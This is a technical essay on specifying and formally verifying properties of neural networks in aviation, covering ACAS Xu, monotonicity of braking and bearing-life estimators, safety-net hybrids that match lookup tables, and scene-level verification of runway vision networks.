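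A more serious criticism is that property 1 requires the score for clear of conflict to stay below 1,500, but the aircraft acts on whichever advisory has the lowest score, whatever its value. Clear of conflict could violate the property with a score of 1,600 and still be the best of the five advisories, or satisfy it with 1,400 and be the worst. The second case occurs in the 2017 results. Reluplex proved property 1 on 41 of the 45 networks and refuted property 2 on 35, so at least 31 networks keep the score below 1,500 throughout the region but make clear of conflict the worst advisory at some point in it. Property 1 can reveal a network whose scores are badly wrong, but it does not express a requirement that a pilot would recognise. Properties 6 and 10 do, because they require the system to leave the aircraft alone when the intruder is far away.

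The properties also leave most situations unconstrained. Ladner and colleagues note that ACAS Xu verification covers only part of the state space. By the limits in the table, properties 1 and 2 cover about one part in 5,000 of a network's input volume. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million, and property 4 has no volume because it fixes ψ at exactly zero. No other properties apply to 40 of the 45 networks. Volume is a crude measure because near-collisions matter more to an engineer than empty sky, but coverage is thinnest for near-collisions.

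Property 3 also applies very late in an encounter. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the remaining 1,800 feet in less than a second. Even an immediate, strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The network is right not to advise clear of conflict then, but advice that could prevent a collision has to come much earlier, at distances the property does not cover.

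Flinkow and colleagues' argument for leaving a controller some freedom justifies a loose requirement on the output, such as permitting any turn, but it doesn't justify a small input region. Engineers can now choose larger regions. Property 7 covers every input of its network, and although Reluplex ran out of time on it, three tools can now decide it in under two minutes. Property 3 could be extended to start several miles out and include slower intruders, and a modern verifier would have a good chance of deciding it.

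Someone would then have to specify the distance at which "clear of conflict" becomes acceptable for every combination of speeds and headings. Experts can easily agree on the extreme cases, which is probably why the ten properties concentrate on them. Between the extremes, only the original table gives a detailed answer. A property that takes its limits from the table tests whether the network agrees with the table, so it loses the independence from the training data that made required outputs attractive.

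## The case for output bounds, monotonicity and agreement with a reference

For many networks, losing independence from the training data is acceptable. When a network estimates a physical quantity or replaces a table that engineers already trust, physics or the table determines which outputs are acceptable, so experts don't have to negotiate them case by case. For example, a component's remaining life cannot be negative, and an aircraft with a burst brake needs at least as much runway as the same aircraft with four good brakes. A network that replaces a table should give the same answers as the table.

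In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a Toulouse doctoral thesis prepared with Airbus, Vidot (2022) points out that engineers can easily qualify numerical models built on physical equations because scientific experts vouch for the equations. A neural network that replaces such a model learns from examples of the model's output rather than from the equations, so someone has to check that the network's output is still consistent with the physics.

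### Output bounds

An output bound requires that

for every x in X, l ≤ f(x) ≤ u

where l and u are the lowest and highest acceptable outputs in the region X. Some limits are physical, as when a fuel estimate has to lie between zero and the capacity of the tank. Others come from the equipment that receives the output. If an elevator can move 25 degrees either way, a network that commands 40 degrees is asking for something the aircraft cannot do.

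Physics can also give a limit that changes with the inputs. Suppose a network estimates braking distance, and the brakes can reduce the aircraft's speed by at most 5 metres per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, the aircraft needs at least v²/10 metres to stop, which is 490 metres at 70 metres per second and 562.5 metres at 75. Any shorter estimate is wrong, and dangerously so. But v² is not linear, so the engineer has to replace the curve with something a verifier accepts. For speeds between 70 and 75, a constant limit of 490 metres is too weak, because the network could answer 500 metres at the higher speed. A constant limit of 562.5 metres is too strict, because it would reject a correct answer of 520 metres at the lower speed. The straight line

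y ≥ 490 + 14.5 · (v − 70)

joins the two ends of the curve and never rises more than about 0.6 metres above it. A network that satisfies this line therefore also satisfies the physical limit, and the line demands almost nothing extra. The engineer can then add a safety margin.

This postcondition relates the output to an input, which version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB query language could not express. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark with the same problem, in which a network steers a taxiing aircraft and its output must stay within a margin of a linear function of its inputs. The benchmark's developers had to add a connection that copies the network's inputs into its output.

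A developer can satisfy any constant bound without training the network well, by clipping the output. Two more ReLU units are enough:

clipped output = u − ReLU(u − l − ReLU(y − l))

The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one lies between 0 and u − l, and the result lies between l and u. Interval propagation proves this immediately, whatever the other weights are, so the proof provides no evidence about the rest of the network. If a network estimates 9,000 hours of remaining life for a bearing that is about to fail, and the upper limit is 5,000, the aircraft receives an estimate of 5,000 hours, which satisfies the bound but could still lead to an accident. Clipping protects other software from absurd values, but the engineer learns more by verifying the output before it is clipped, because a counterexample there shows where training went wrong.

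Some models have bounds built into their structure. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes an engine-life estimator that is not a neural network. It blends a tree's leaf values with weights that sum to one, so the estimate stays within the declared range if every leaf value does. As with clipping, this doesn't make the estimate correct. The paper acknowledges that its built-in rule about the end of an engine's life does not cover a failure that the leaves do not detect. Its developers ran no solver and claim no certification credit, arguing only that a solver could handle a model of this form, unlike an unconstrained network with a million parameters.

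### Monotonicity

Monotonicity compares two situations, so an engineer can require it without knowing the correct output for either. If the output should never fall when input i rises, the property is

for every x and x′ in X, if x_i ≤ x′_i and all other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

To check it, the engineer gives the verifier two copies of the network and links their inputs. Suppose a small network estimates braking distance in kilometres from the depth of water on the runway, w, on a scale from 0 to 1:

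y = 1 + w − 2 · ReLU(w − 0.5)

More water should never shorten the distance. To look for a counterexample, the verifier solves

0 ≤ w ≤ w′ ≤ 1

y = 1 + w − 2 · ReLU(w − 0.5)

y′ = 1 + w′ − 2 · ReLU(w′ − 0.5)

y > y′

One solution is w = 0.5 and w′ = 1, where the estimate falls from 1.5 to 1 kilometre. If the network also took speed and weight as inputs, both copies would receive the same speed and weight.

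A simpler check fixes one of the two situations, usually at a test point. The network's output there is a known number, so the verifier needs only one copy of the network, as with local robustness. However, this local check can miss violations. Starting from a dry runway, where y = 1, the verifier searches for a greater depth with an estimate below 1. It finds none, because the lowest estimate on a wet runway is exactly 1, at w = 1. The network passes even though its estimate falls as w increases from 0.5 to 1, because the check never compares two wet runways with each other.

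For a continuous input, a network is monotone exactly when its slope never has the wrong sign. Vidot notes that this equivalence fails for discrete inputs, which are common in industry. If the water sensor in the example reported only 0 or 0.6, the estimates would be 1 and 1.4 kilometres, so the network would be monotone over the values it can receive, even though its slope is negative between 0.5 and 0.6. The two-copy check handles both kinds of input.

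### ForMuLA and the bearing-wear estimator

The best-known attempt to use these properties in certification is ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a project that EASA and Collins Aerospace completed in April 2023. Its test case is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment.

The network's input is a table of numbers covering a window of time, with readings from several sensors at successive moments. It may also include the flight phase, the mission and the surroundings. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole window, turns the table into one estimate. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, released trained models, example properties and test data. Collins had already entered the estimator in the 2022 verification competition, according to *The Third International Verification of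 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), and Ladner and colleagues still list it in 2026. The benchmark has three networks, which differ in their number of filters and the size of their input, and three kinds of property:

| Property | Input region | Required output | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Some readings vary around a test point | The estimate stays close to its original value | 2 to 16 readings vary, by 5% to 40% |
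| Monotonicity | Readings shift in one direction from a test point | The estimate moves only in the expected direction | Shifts of 5% to 20% |
| If-then | Readings lie in stated ranges | The estimate lies in an expected range | Several widths of range |

The first two properties are local. A script picks random test points and generates a query around each. For example, if a vibration reading at a test point is 2.0, a 20% shift covers readings from 2.0 to 2.4, and the estimated life must not rise above its value at 2.0. The if-then properties bound the output over particular regions, so they do not depend on a test point.

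*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) describes how Collins checked the estimator. The team wanted properties that hold for all inputs, but replaced each global property with a set of local ones at the test points so that they could use existing tools efficiently. They then combined abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval propagation, with simulation to look for counterexamples. Queries that neither method settles remain open. The team leaves to future work the experimental evidence that local checks can stand in for a global property, and a limit on the error this introduces. Until that work is done, the results apply only around the test points. The runway example shows how a network can pass a local check and still violate a global property.

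Kirov and colleagues conclude from their numerical results that the approach is applicable. EASA says in its summary that the demonstrations provided "concrete evidence" that formal methods and supporting statistics can help to assess data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The summary gives no count of properties proved or refuted. The main difficulty EASA names is that the tools need further development before they can handle larger machine-learning applications.

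The certification claims are modest. According to Cofer, one of Collins's goals was for EASA to validate formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for a set of key objectives. EASA says the ForMuLA project identified some methods as efficient means of compliance. But in its concept paper, published eleven months after the project ended, EASA still described formal methods as apparently limited to local evaluations. That fairly describes what ForMuLA did for stability and monotonicity.

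The estimator is also low-risk because its output supports maintenance on the ground. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* explains that, under the maintenance-planning method MSG-3, airlines can take credit for this kind of health monitoring only for tasks that do not affect safety. Collins suggests that a similar function could one day inform pilots during flight, which would probably require stronger evidence.

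#### Whether wear justifies the property

The physical argument for monotonicity is that wear does not reverse. Milani, Zappalá and Watson describe bearing degradation as a highly monotonic process, in which irreversible damage starts at a microscopic scale and spreads until the bearing fails. Remaining life should therefore fall over time. But a higher reading from any one sensor does not necessarily mean a shorter life, because a heavier load or a higher speed can also increase vibration. An engineer must therefore justify monotonicity separately for each input that the property covers.

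*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) comes closer to the physical argument. It studies a network that estimates the remaining life of a turbine engine from 17 measurements. For each moment, a verifier calculates the range of estimates that noisy measurements could produce. The monotonicity check then examines the trend across that range and those from earlier moments.

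Kirov and Rollini classify stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements, and a network can satisfy both and still give inaccurate estimates. Of the three kinds of property in the benchmark, only the if-then ranges could expose a network that gives the same answer for every bearing, and writing those ranges requires knowing roughly how long a bearing with given readings should last.

### How much of the input space breaks the rule

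A monotonicity check normally stops at the first counterexample, so the engineer does not learn whether the network fails in a small region of its input space or almost everywhere. Vidot developed a method that measures how widely the network fails and applied it to an Airbus research network that estimates braking distance. The network has 15 inputs, ten of which describe the state of the aircraft's four brakes, and two hidden layers with 30 and 29 ReLU units.

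Each brake can be normal, altered, in emergency mode, burst or released, and the braking experts ranked these modes from best to worst in that order. One brake state is worse than another if no brake is in a better mode and at least one is in a worse mode. The network should predict at least as long a distance for the worse state. The property does not apply to pairs of states that cannot be ranked, such as when the left side has one normal and one burst brake in the first state and two brakes in emergency mode in the second.

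The inputs record how many brakes on each side are in each mode, but not which brake is which. This leaves 15 combinations per side and 225 for the aircraft, which form 10,800 ranked pairs. For each pair, Vidot encoded two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program and asked the solver Gurobi up to two questions:

1. Does any setting of the remaining inputs give the worse brakes a shorter distance? If not, the property holds for the whole pair.
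2. If so, does any setting obey the rule? If not, the property fails for the whole pair.

When some inputs in a range obey the rule and others break it, the method divides that range into smaller ones and checks each of them. The ranges where every input breaks the rule give a lower bound on the share of the input space that breaks it. Adding the ranges that are still mixed gives an upper bound.

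| Round | Cells in the full division | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The network therefore breaks the rule on between 1.39% and 1.61% of the space. The five rounds took less than ten hours on a laptop. The first round proved the property for more than 88% of the ranked pairs, and the later rounds located the failures more precisely.

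Vidot argues that a network with known failures can still be certifiable, because authorities assess the safety of the whole system. If the developers know where the network violates monotonicity, they can have a conventional function take over there. They could instead try to make the network monotone everywhere, but training penalties don't guarantee this, and Vidot says a special architecture may be harder to train and less accurate.

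Finding the failures does not show which estimate is wrong. Suppose the network predicts 1,300 metres with four normal brakes and 1,250 metres with one altered brake. The first estimate may be too long, which is only inefficient, or the second may be too short, which is dangerous. The developers have to distrust both or compare them with the original numerical model.

The percentage is also hard to interpret as a risk, because it counts a landing with four burst brakes the same as one with a single altered brake, and a one-metre drop the same as a 300-metre drop. Vidot proposes that future work measure the size of the drop, which would help an engineer decide whether 1.5% is tolerable.

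### Agreement with a table

If the original model or table is available, an engineer can ask for more than a bound or a direction. Agreement requires that

for every x in the ODD, |f(x) − T(x)| ≤ δ

where T is the reference model and δ is the permitted difference. When the output is an advisory, the two must choose the same one. This is a far stronger requirement than any discussed so far, because the reference gives an answer for every input. A constant network cannot pass unless the reference is nearly constant too.

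The reference has to be in a form the verifier can use. Tables and simple formulas work because an engineer can divide their inputs into regions and write limits for each. A slow physical simulation does not work because it gives results only at the points where someone has run it.

Cofer counts fuel measurement and ACAS Xu among the functions that do not need machine learning, and for which developers use networks only to save memory or computing time. Cofer thinks developers may be able to show that a network for these functions has no unintended behaviour. Cofer suggests that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could be acceptable up to DAL A if formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data support them.

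#### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

A network that compresses the ACAS Xu table will almost never match it everywhere, so Damour and colleagues proposed in 2021 to keep the parts of the table that the network gets wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes this hybrid design. The developers divide the input space into boxes whose edges are the values at which the table has entries. For each box, a verifier checks whether every advisory the network could give there is consistent with the table. If all the entries around a box advise a weak left turn, for example, the network must not advise a right turn anywhere inside it. When the verifier cannot confirm this consistency, the developers store the table entries for that box in a second, much smaller table called the safety net.

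In flight, a check module first tests whether the current situation falls in a box stored in the safety net. If it does, the system uses the original table entry; otherwise it uses the network's output. If the verifier cannot settle a box, storing it in the safety net takes some memory but does not compromise safety. This makes incomplete methods much more useful here than for an ordinary proof. Damour and colleagues used DeepPoly, a fast bounding method, and passed the undecided boxes to the SMT-based tools Reluplex and Planet.

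The study covered only a small part of ACAS Xu. It fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters with no vertical separation left (τ = 0), which gave 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. The two best network designs agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases, and their safety nets took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes. The networks reportedly took up 122 and 218 megabytes. The 122-megabyte figure looks too high for layers of 50 units, since the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues verified have layers of the same width and together take up less than 3 megabytes.

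#### Checking every grid point

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), replaces the verifier with an exhaustive search. The team used two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes, HCAS for turn advisories and VCAS for climb and descent advisories. Each has a table with a finite number of grid points. After training, the team ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network gave a different one. This proves that the networks and stored corrections together match the table at every grid point.

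The networks only had to memorise the table, not generalise from it, so the team used the whole table as both training and test data. The team also trained the networks only on which advisory has the best score, instead of on all the scores. For small VCAS networks, this typically reduced the number of corrections by a factor of ten or more.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
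| Grid points that the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time on a workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per advisory on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

ACAS X updates its advice about once a second, so speed is not a problem. The DLR team compares the two systems' memory use with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, and with the 512 megabytes in a current flight management computer. Both systems would fit in that computer, and the team estimates that a more compact format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB.

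The comparison with 4 GiB is misleading because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than ACAS X. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points in total and VCAS about 36.5 million. The combined system gives only an advisory at each point, which fits in one byte. A plain list of the correct advisories would therefore take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets the team built, and would need no trained network. The proposed compact format would make the VCAS Safety Net smaller than this list, but packing two advisories into each byte would cut the list to about 17 MiB.

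A network might still save memory at full scale. The team estimates that the complete ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each part of the table, more than 20,000 times as many as HCAS. The size of a Safety Net for that system depends on how often the networks would be wrong, which nobody has measured. The team says its results demonstrate a method and do not predict the size of a certified product.

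The team also maps the method to EASA's objectives. LM-04 requires a bound on the generalisation gap, which the team argues is zero because the developers have checked every point in the discretised ODD. For LM-10, the exhaustive check verifies the requirement that the system match the table. Both arguments are sound for a system that only receives grid points. The team also claims to meet LM-12, on stability, as a by-product of the check. This is less convincing because matching the table does not show that neighbouring entries contain the same advisory. A little sensor noise could still change the advice.

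### Between the grid points

An aircraft will almost never be exactly at a grid point. If developers check a network only at grid points but run it on continuous inputs, it could give any advisory between them. Agreement at the grid points is therefore not a guarantee for real flight without a further argument.

The DLR team's solution is to round every input to the nearest grid point before the system uses it, a technique Cofer also mentions for simple systems. The network then receives only checked inputs, but the aircraft's actual situation may differ from the rounded one. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced over 360 degrees, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, this is a sideways error of about 1,600 feet.

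Rounding also changes the advice. The original systems interpolate, blending the scores of the surrounding grid points. Suppose the highest score wins, and "clear of conflict" scores 10 and "weak left" scores 0 at one point, while at the next they score 0 and 4. For an aircraft 60% of the way from the first point to the second, interpolation gives 4 and 2.4, so the advice is "clear of conflict". Rounding uses the scores at the second point, so the advice is "weak left". The DLR team acknowledges that it deliberately departs from the original design, and leaves guarantees over continuous regions to future work.

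Damour and colleagues avoid the problem by using boxes, because a verifier covers every point inside a box. This takes more computation, and the requirement is weaker wherever the table entries around a box differ, since several advisories may then be acceptable.

For a numerical output, a limit on the slope can also fill the gaps. If the network's output changes by at most L_f per unit of distance, the reference's by at most L_T, and no input is further than d from a grid point, then the difference between them is at most

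(largest difference at any grid point) + (L_f + L_T) · d

A fuel estimator might differ from its reference by at most 1 kilogram at grid points 0.1 volts apart, with neither function changing by more than 50 kilograms per volt. Their difference then changes by at most 100 kilograms per volt, and every input is within 0.05 volts of a grid point, so the difference is at most 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6 kilograms everywhere. Halving the spacing reduces this bound to 3.5 kilograms. With five inputs, halving every spacing multiplies the number of grid points by about 32, so the method only works for functions with few inputs or gentle slopes.

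### Errors in the reference

A network that matches its reference also reproduces the reference's mistakes. The ACAS Xu table is an approximation, because its developers reduced the original optimisation's output by a factor of about 180, so a network could match the table perfectly and still differ from the original logic. HCAS simplifies further by assuming that both aircraft fly at exactly 200 feet per second. The standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots, or about 1,000 feet per second, so the proof of complete agreement does not cover, for example, an intruder flying at twice the assumed speed.

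These errors would exist without the network too, and engineers can look for them directly in the reference. They can check whether a table ever advises "clear of conflict" for a close, approaching intruder in one pass through its entries, without a verifier. Simulations and flight tests of the original logic provide more evidence. Proving agreement lets developers reuse this evidence for the network. If the reference never exceeds a limit u, and the network always stays within δ of the reference, then the network never exceeds u + δ. If the two always give the same advisory, every result about the table's advice also applies to the network.

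## The case for scene-level properties in vision networks

A vision network has no reference table, because nobody can list the right answer for every possible image. An engineer can still say what the network should do, such as report how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The precondition is harder to specify, because nobody can write "contains a runway" as a condition on pixels. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established method mathematically describes the range of real images a system might meet.

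One answer is to write the precondition about the scene and let a model of the camera supply the pixels. If g is that model, the property becomes

for every s in S and z in Z, f(g(s, z)) lies in Y(s)

Here s holds the quantities that determine the right answer, such as the aircraft's position and heading, and z holds things that change the image but not the answer, such as lighting or skid marks. The limits on s are in metres and degrees, like the parameters of an ODD. The acceptable outputs Y(s) can change with the scene, so an engineer can require the estimated offset to stay within 1 metre of the true offset, for every true offset up to 10 metres. Local robustness can't express this, because it fixes one right answer for the whole region.

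### Why pixel distance suits cameras badly

Local robustness lets every pixel vary independently by up to ε, but weather changes pixels together. Thin, even haze of strength h mixes each pixel value x with a grey level a:

x′ = (1 − h)·x + h·a

With h = 0.1 and a = 0.8, a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.08 and a white one falls from 1 to 0.98. The whole change depends on one number. The smallest pixel box that contains the hazy image has ε = 0.08, and it also contains many speckled images that no weather produces. Kouvaros and colleagues found counterexamples for half of Boeing's test images at ε = 0.01, so a robustness query at 0.08 would probably fail even if the network were fully robust to haze.

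Camera movement is a worse problem for local robustness, because shifting the image by one pixel can change a pixel beside a painted line from black to white. To include the shifted image, ε must then be 1, and a box that large contains every possible image. Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that perception systems need richer properties than local robustness.

### Bounding each pixel over a small camera movement

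The simplest scene-level method still gives the verifier a pixel box, but builds the box from camera movement. An engineer projects the scene for a small range of camera positions, finds each pixel's lowest and highest values, and uses those limits as the precondition. The box is therefore wide only where movement changes the image. For example, a pixel on a plain wall might stay at 0.70 while one near a door frame ranges from 0.30 to 0.34.

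Ladner and colleagues describe MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP task of this kind. Its developers projected dense three-dimensional point clouds of indoor scenes into colour images of 32 × 56 pixels. A network must give the object the same label, out of 20, while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 instances, proving 93 and finding counterexamples for 6.

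The movements are tiny, typically limited to 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees either way. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second crosses that range in 4 microseconds, and an engineer would need 50,000 such boxes to cover one metre in one direction. Wider ranges quickly make the box useless, because once an edge can cross a pixel, that pixel's limits span every value between the colours on either side of the edge. The box also ignores how the pixels change together, so a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces. The proof covers the whole movement only if the pixel limits do, and limits computed from a sample of camera positions could miss an extreme value in between. Longuet and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their histogram boxes for satellite reaction wheels.

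*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) uses a tighter set, made up of all weighted averages of an original image and several altered copies. This works for brightness, since averaging a dark and a bright copy gives the same scene at medium brightness, but not for movement. Suppose a bright line is in column 1 of one image and column 3 of the other. Halfway through the movement the line is in column 2, but every average of the two images is dark there. A proof over the averages would therefore not cover the line's positions between columns 1 and 3.

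### A network that draws the runway

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates the image. They joined this network to the controller to form a single network that an ordinary verifier can analyse. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two further numbers.

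The aircraft is a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with a camera on its right wing. Software crops each picture, turns it grey, shrinks it to 8 × 16 pixels and adjusts the brightness so that the average value is 0.5. From these 128 values the network estimates the offset from the centreline, p, in metres, and the heading error, θ, in degrees. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle in degrees:

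φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft 2 metres off the centreline and pointing straight along the runway gets 1.48 degrees of steering back towards the centre. If the network underestimates the offset by a metre, the steering is 0.74 degrees too weak.

#### Training the generator

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, at offsets of up to 11 metres and heading errors of up to 30 degrees. They used the images to train a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator produces an image for a given position and heading, and the discriminator classifies images as generated or from the simulator. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify images more accurately and the generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies.

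The generator also receives two latent variables, numbers between −1 and 1 with no assigned meaning. They account for differences between images taken at the same offset and heading. For example, whether a dash of the centreline is in view depends on how far along the runway the aircraft is.

Generators that produce good images usually have convolutional layers, but most verifiers at the time worked only on plain feed-forward ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a smaller ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy the first generator's images. They also tried training the small network directly against the discriminator, but it learned to draw only the gaps between the dashes.

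#### What the verifier proved

The team divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree across. For each cell, a verifier calculated the lowest and highest steering angles that any image from the generator could lead to. It used zonotope bounds and split the input region to find each extreme to within 0.0001. The team kept the latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images outside that range.

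The aim was to show that the aircraft stays on the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre, and moves towards the middle. Combining the steering ranges with the equations of motion showed both for a large set of starting points. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves it. If the initial heading error is under 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a narrow region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably has no room to turn.

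#### How well the generator draws

These results hold only for images that the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues measured how well those images cover the recorded ones. For each recorded image, they again used a verifier to search for the closest image that the generator could produce. They measured closeness by Euclidean distance, where changing one pixel from white to black is a distance of 1. The generator's recall is the share of recorded images that are within a chosen distance of an image it can produce.

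The small network that copied the first generator had clearly better recall than the one trained against the discriminator. Its worst miss, near the limit of the recorded positions, was a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge line. In simulated runs from nine starting positions, the aircraft followed similar paths whether the steering network received simulator images or generated ones.

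#### Competition tasks with generators

Other researchers have turned the taxiing network and similar designs into competition tasks. The table gives results for the best tools in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues.

| Task | What varies | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing (LinearizeNN) | Offset, heading error and two latent variables | Steering within a band around a linear formula | 59 proved, 1 refuted |
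| Obstacle distance (cGAN) | Distance to a vehicle ahead and four latent variables | Estimated distance within a range slightly wider than the input range | 8 proved, 12 refuted, 1 unsettled |
| Distribution shift | Latent variables that control the slant of a handwritten digit | Same digit | 64 proved, 8 refuted |

The taxiing task divides the inputs into small regions and gives each its own linear formula. With x for the four inputs and y for the output, the property is

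A·x + b + u_low ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + u_high

where u_low and u_high set the edges of the band. Nine tools settled all 60 instances. Its proposers had approximated the controller with linear pieces, which are easier to analyse than a network, and wanted to confirm that the approximation error stays inside the band.

The proof therefore shows that the linear pieces describe the network well, but a network that steers off the runway could still pass. A property of the same form could test correctness if its formula came from the steering law. Putting the true offset and heading error into φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ gives the steering angle that perfect vision would produce. A band of 1 degree around that angle would limit the effect of the network's estimation errors.

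Failures in the obstacle task are hard to interpret. One network draws a vehicle at a requested distance, in an image of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, and another estimates the distance from the drawing. When the estimate falls outside the permitted range, the verifier can't determine whether the drawing or the estimate is wrong. This ambiguity affects the 12 of 21 instances that were refuted, and an engineer would have to inspect the counterexample images before attributing the failures to the estimator, which is the network that will fly.

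### A geometric model of the camera

Runway markings have standard dimensions, so an engineer can calculate where they appear in an image instead of training a network to draw them. In a pinhole camera model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears

u = F·X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where F is the focal length in pixels. Take F = 1,000 and a runway edge 20 metres to the side. If the aircraft is between 900 and 1,000 metres away and its sideways position is uncertain by 1 metre, the edge appears between 1,000 × 19 / 1,000 = 19 and 1,000 × 21 / 900 = 23.3 pixels from the centre. This range covers 100 metres of approach, which is millions of times the movement in the MetaRoom task.

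In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) do this calculation for a camera's full pose (three position coordinates and three angles). Their algorithm bounds the sines and cosines of the angles, then the rotation, then the position in the image of each corner of the marking. It then switches on every pixel that the marking could cover from any pose in the set, producing one image that contains all the possible ones.

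They use these images to estimate a pose from a picture. Before operation, software divides the possible poses into boxes and calculates the containing image for each. When the camera takes a picture, the software discards every box whose containing image can't contain it, then uses the positions of the marking's corners to shrink the remaining boxes. If the camera model is right, the true pose is in one of these smaller boxes. The team reports tight estimates on synthetic images and on noisy real ones.

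This gives a guaranteed pose without trusting a trained estimator. A developer who prefers a trained network could use the containing images as preconditions for verifying it. The images here are simple, though. They come from an event-based camera, which reacts to changes in brightness, and each pixel is either on or off. Katz and colleagues object that complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric mapping from the aircraft's state to the image. The objection is fair for grass, shadows and tyre marks, but weaker for painted markings of known size.

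### Boxes around runways

A formal property needs to define a vision network's output as carefully as its input. A landing system often works in two stages, as in a design by Daedalean. An object detector draws a rectangle around the runway, and a second network finds the runway's corners in the cropped image.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, a study by Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, state a property for the detector. For every disturbed version x of an image, the highest-scoring box must overlap the true box well enough:

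IoU(box(x), true box) ≥ t

IoU stands for intersection over union, the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If A and B are the areas of the two boxes and I is the shared area,

IoU = I / (A + B − I)

Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. Cohen and colleagues used t = 0.5.

#### Why the ratio is hard to bound

Intersection over union (IoU) is a ratio of areas, which are products of coordinates, so it is neither linear, as most verifiers require, nor piecewise linear. It is also neither convex nor concave, which rules out the usual shortcuts for finding a minimum.

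Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels, and a verifier has shown that each side of the predicted box is within 1 pixel of the true side. Interval arithmetic treats the areas separately. The shared area could be as small as 8 × 8 = 64, and the predicted area as large as 12 × 12 = 144, so the lower bound is

64 / (100 + 144 − 64) = 0.36

This is below 0.5, so the proof fails. But the calculation treats the box as 8 and 12 pixels wide at once, which is impossible. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the fact that IoU always rises when one side of the predicted box moves towards the true side, wherever the other three are. The minimum must therefore occur with all four sides at an extreme, which leaves 16 boxes to check. Here the worst is the 8-by-8 box, with an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64, so the property holds. If the ranges are so wide that the left side could pass the right side, the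 box can vanish and the minimum is 0.

The 16 boxes give the exact minimum for the given ranges, but those ranges come from linear relaxation, so a failed proof doesn't show that the detector is unstable.

#### Results on runway images

The test images were synthetic views of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from 0.6 to 2 kilometres away, resized to 256 × 256 pixels. A small convolutional network predicted the four sides of the box. The table shows the share of images for which the team proved an IoU of at least 0.5, using CROWN to bound the sides.

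| Disturbance | Size | Interval arithmetic on the ratio | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

Cohen and colleagues report using 40 images, but their percentages for noise and brightness fit a total of 36 and those for contrast fit 97, so comparisons between disturbances are rough. Even so, proofs succeeded for brightness changes about ten times as large as the white noise, which supports the argument for modelling how light really changes an image. The disturbances are still small in absolute terms. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest brightness change in the table is a shift of about two levels on an 8-bit camera's 256-level scale.

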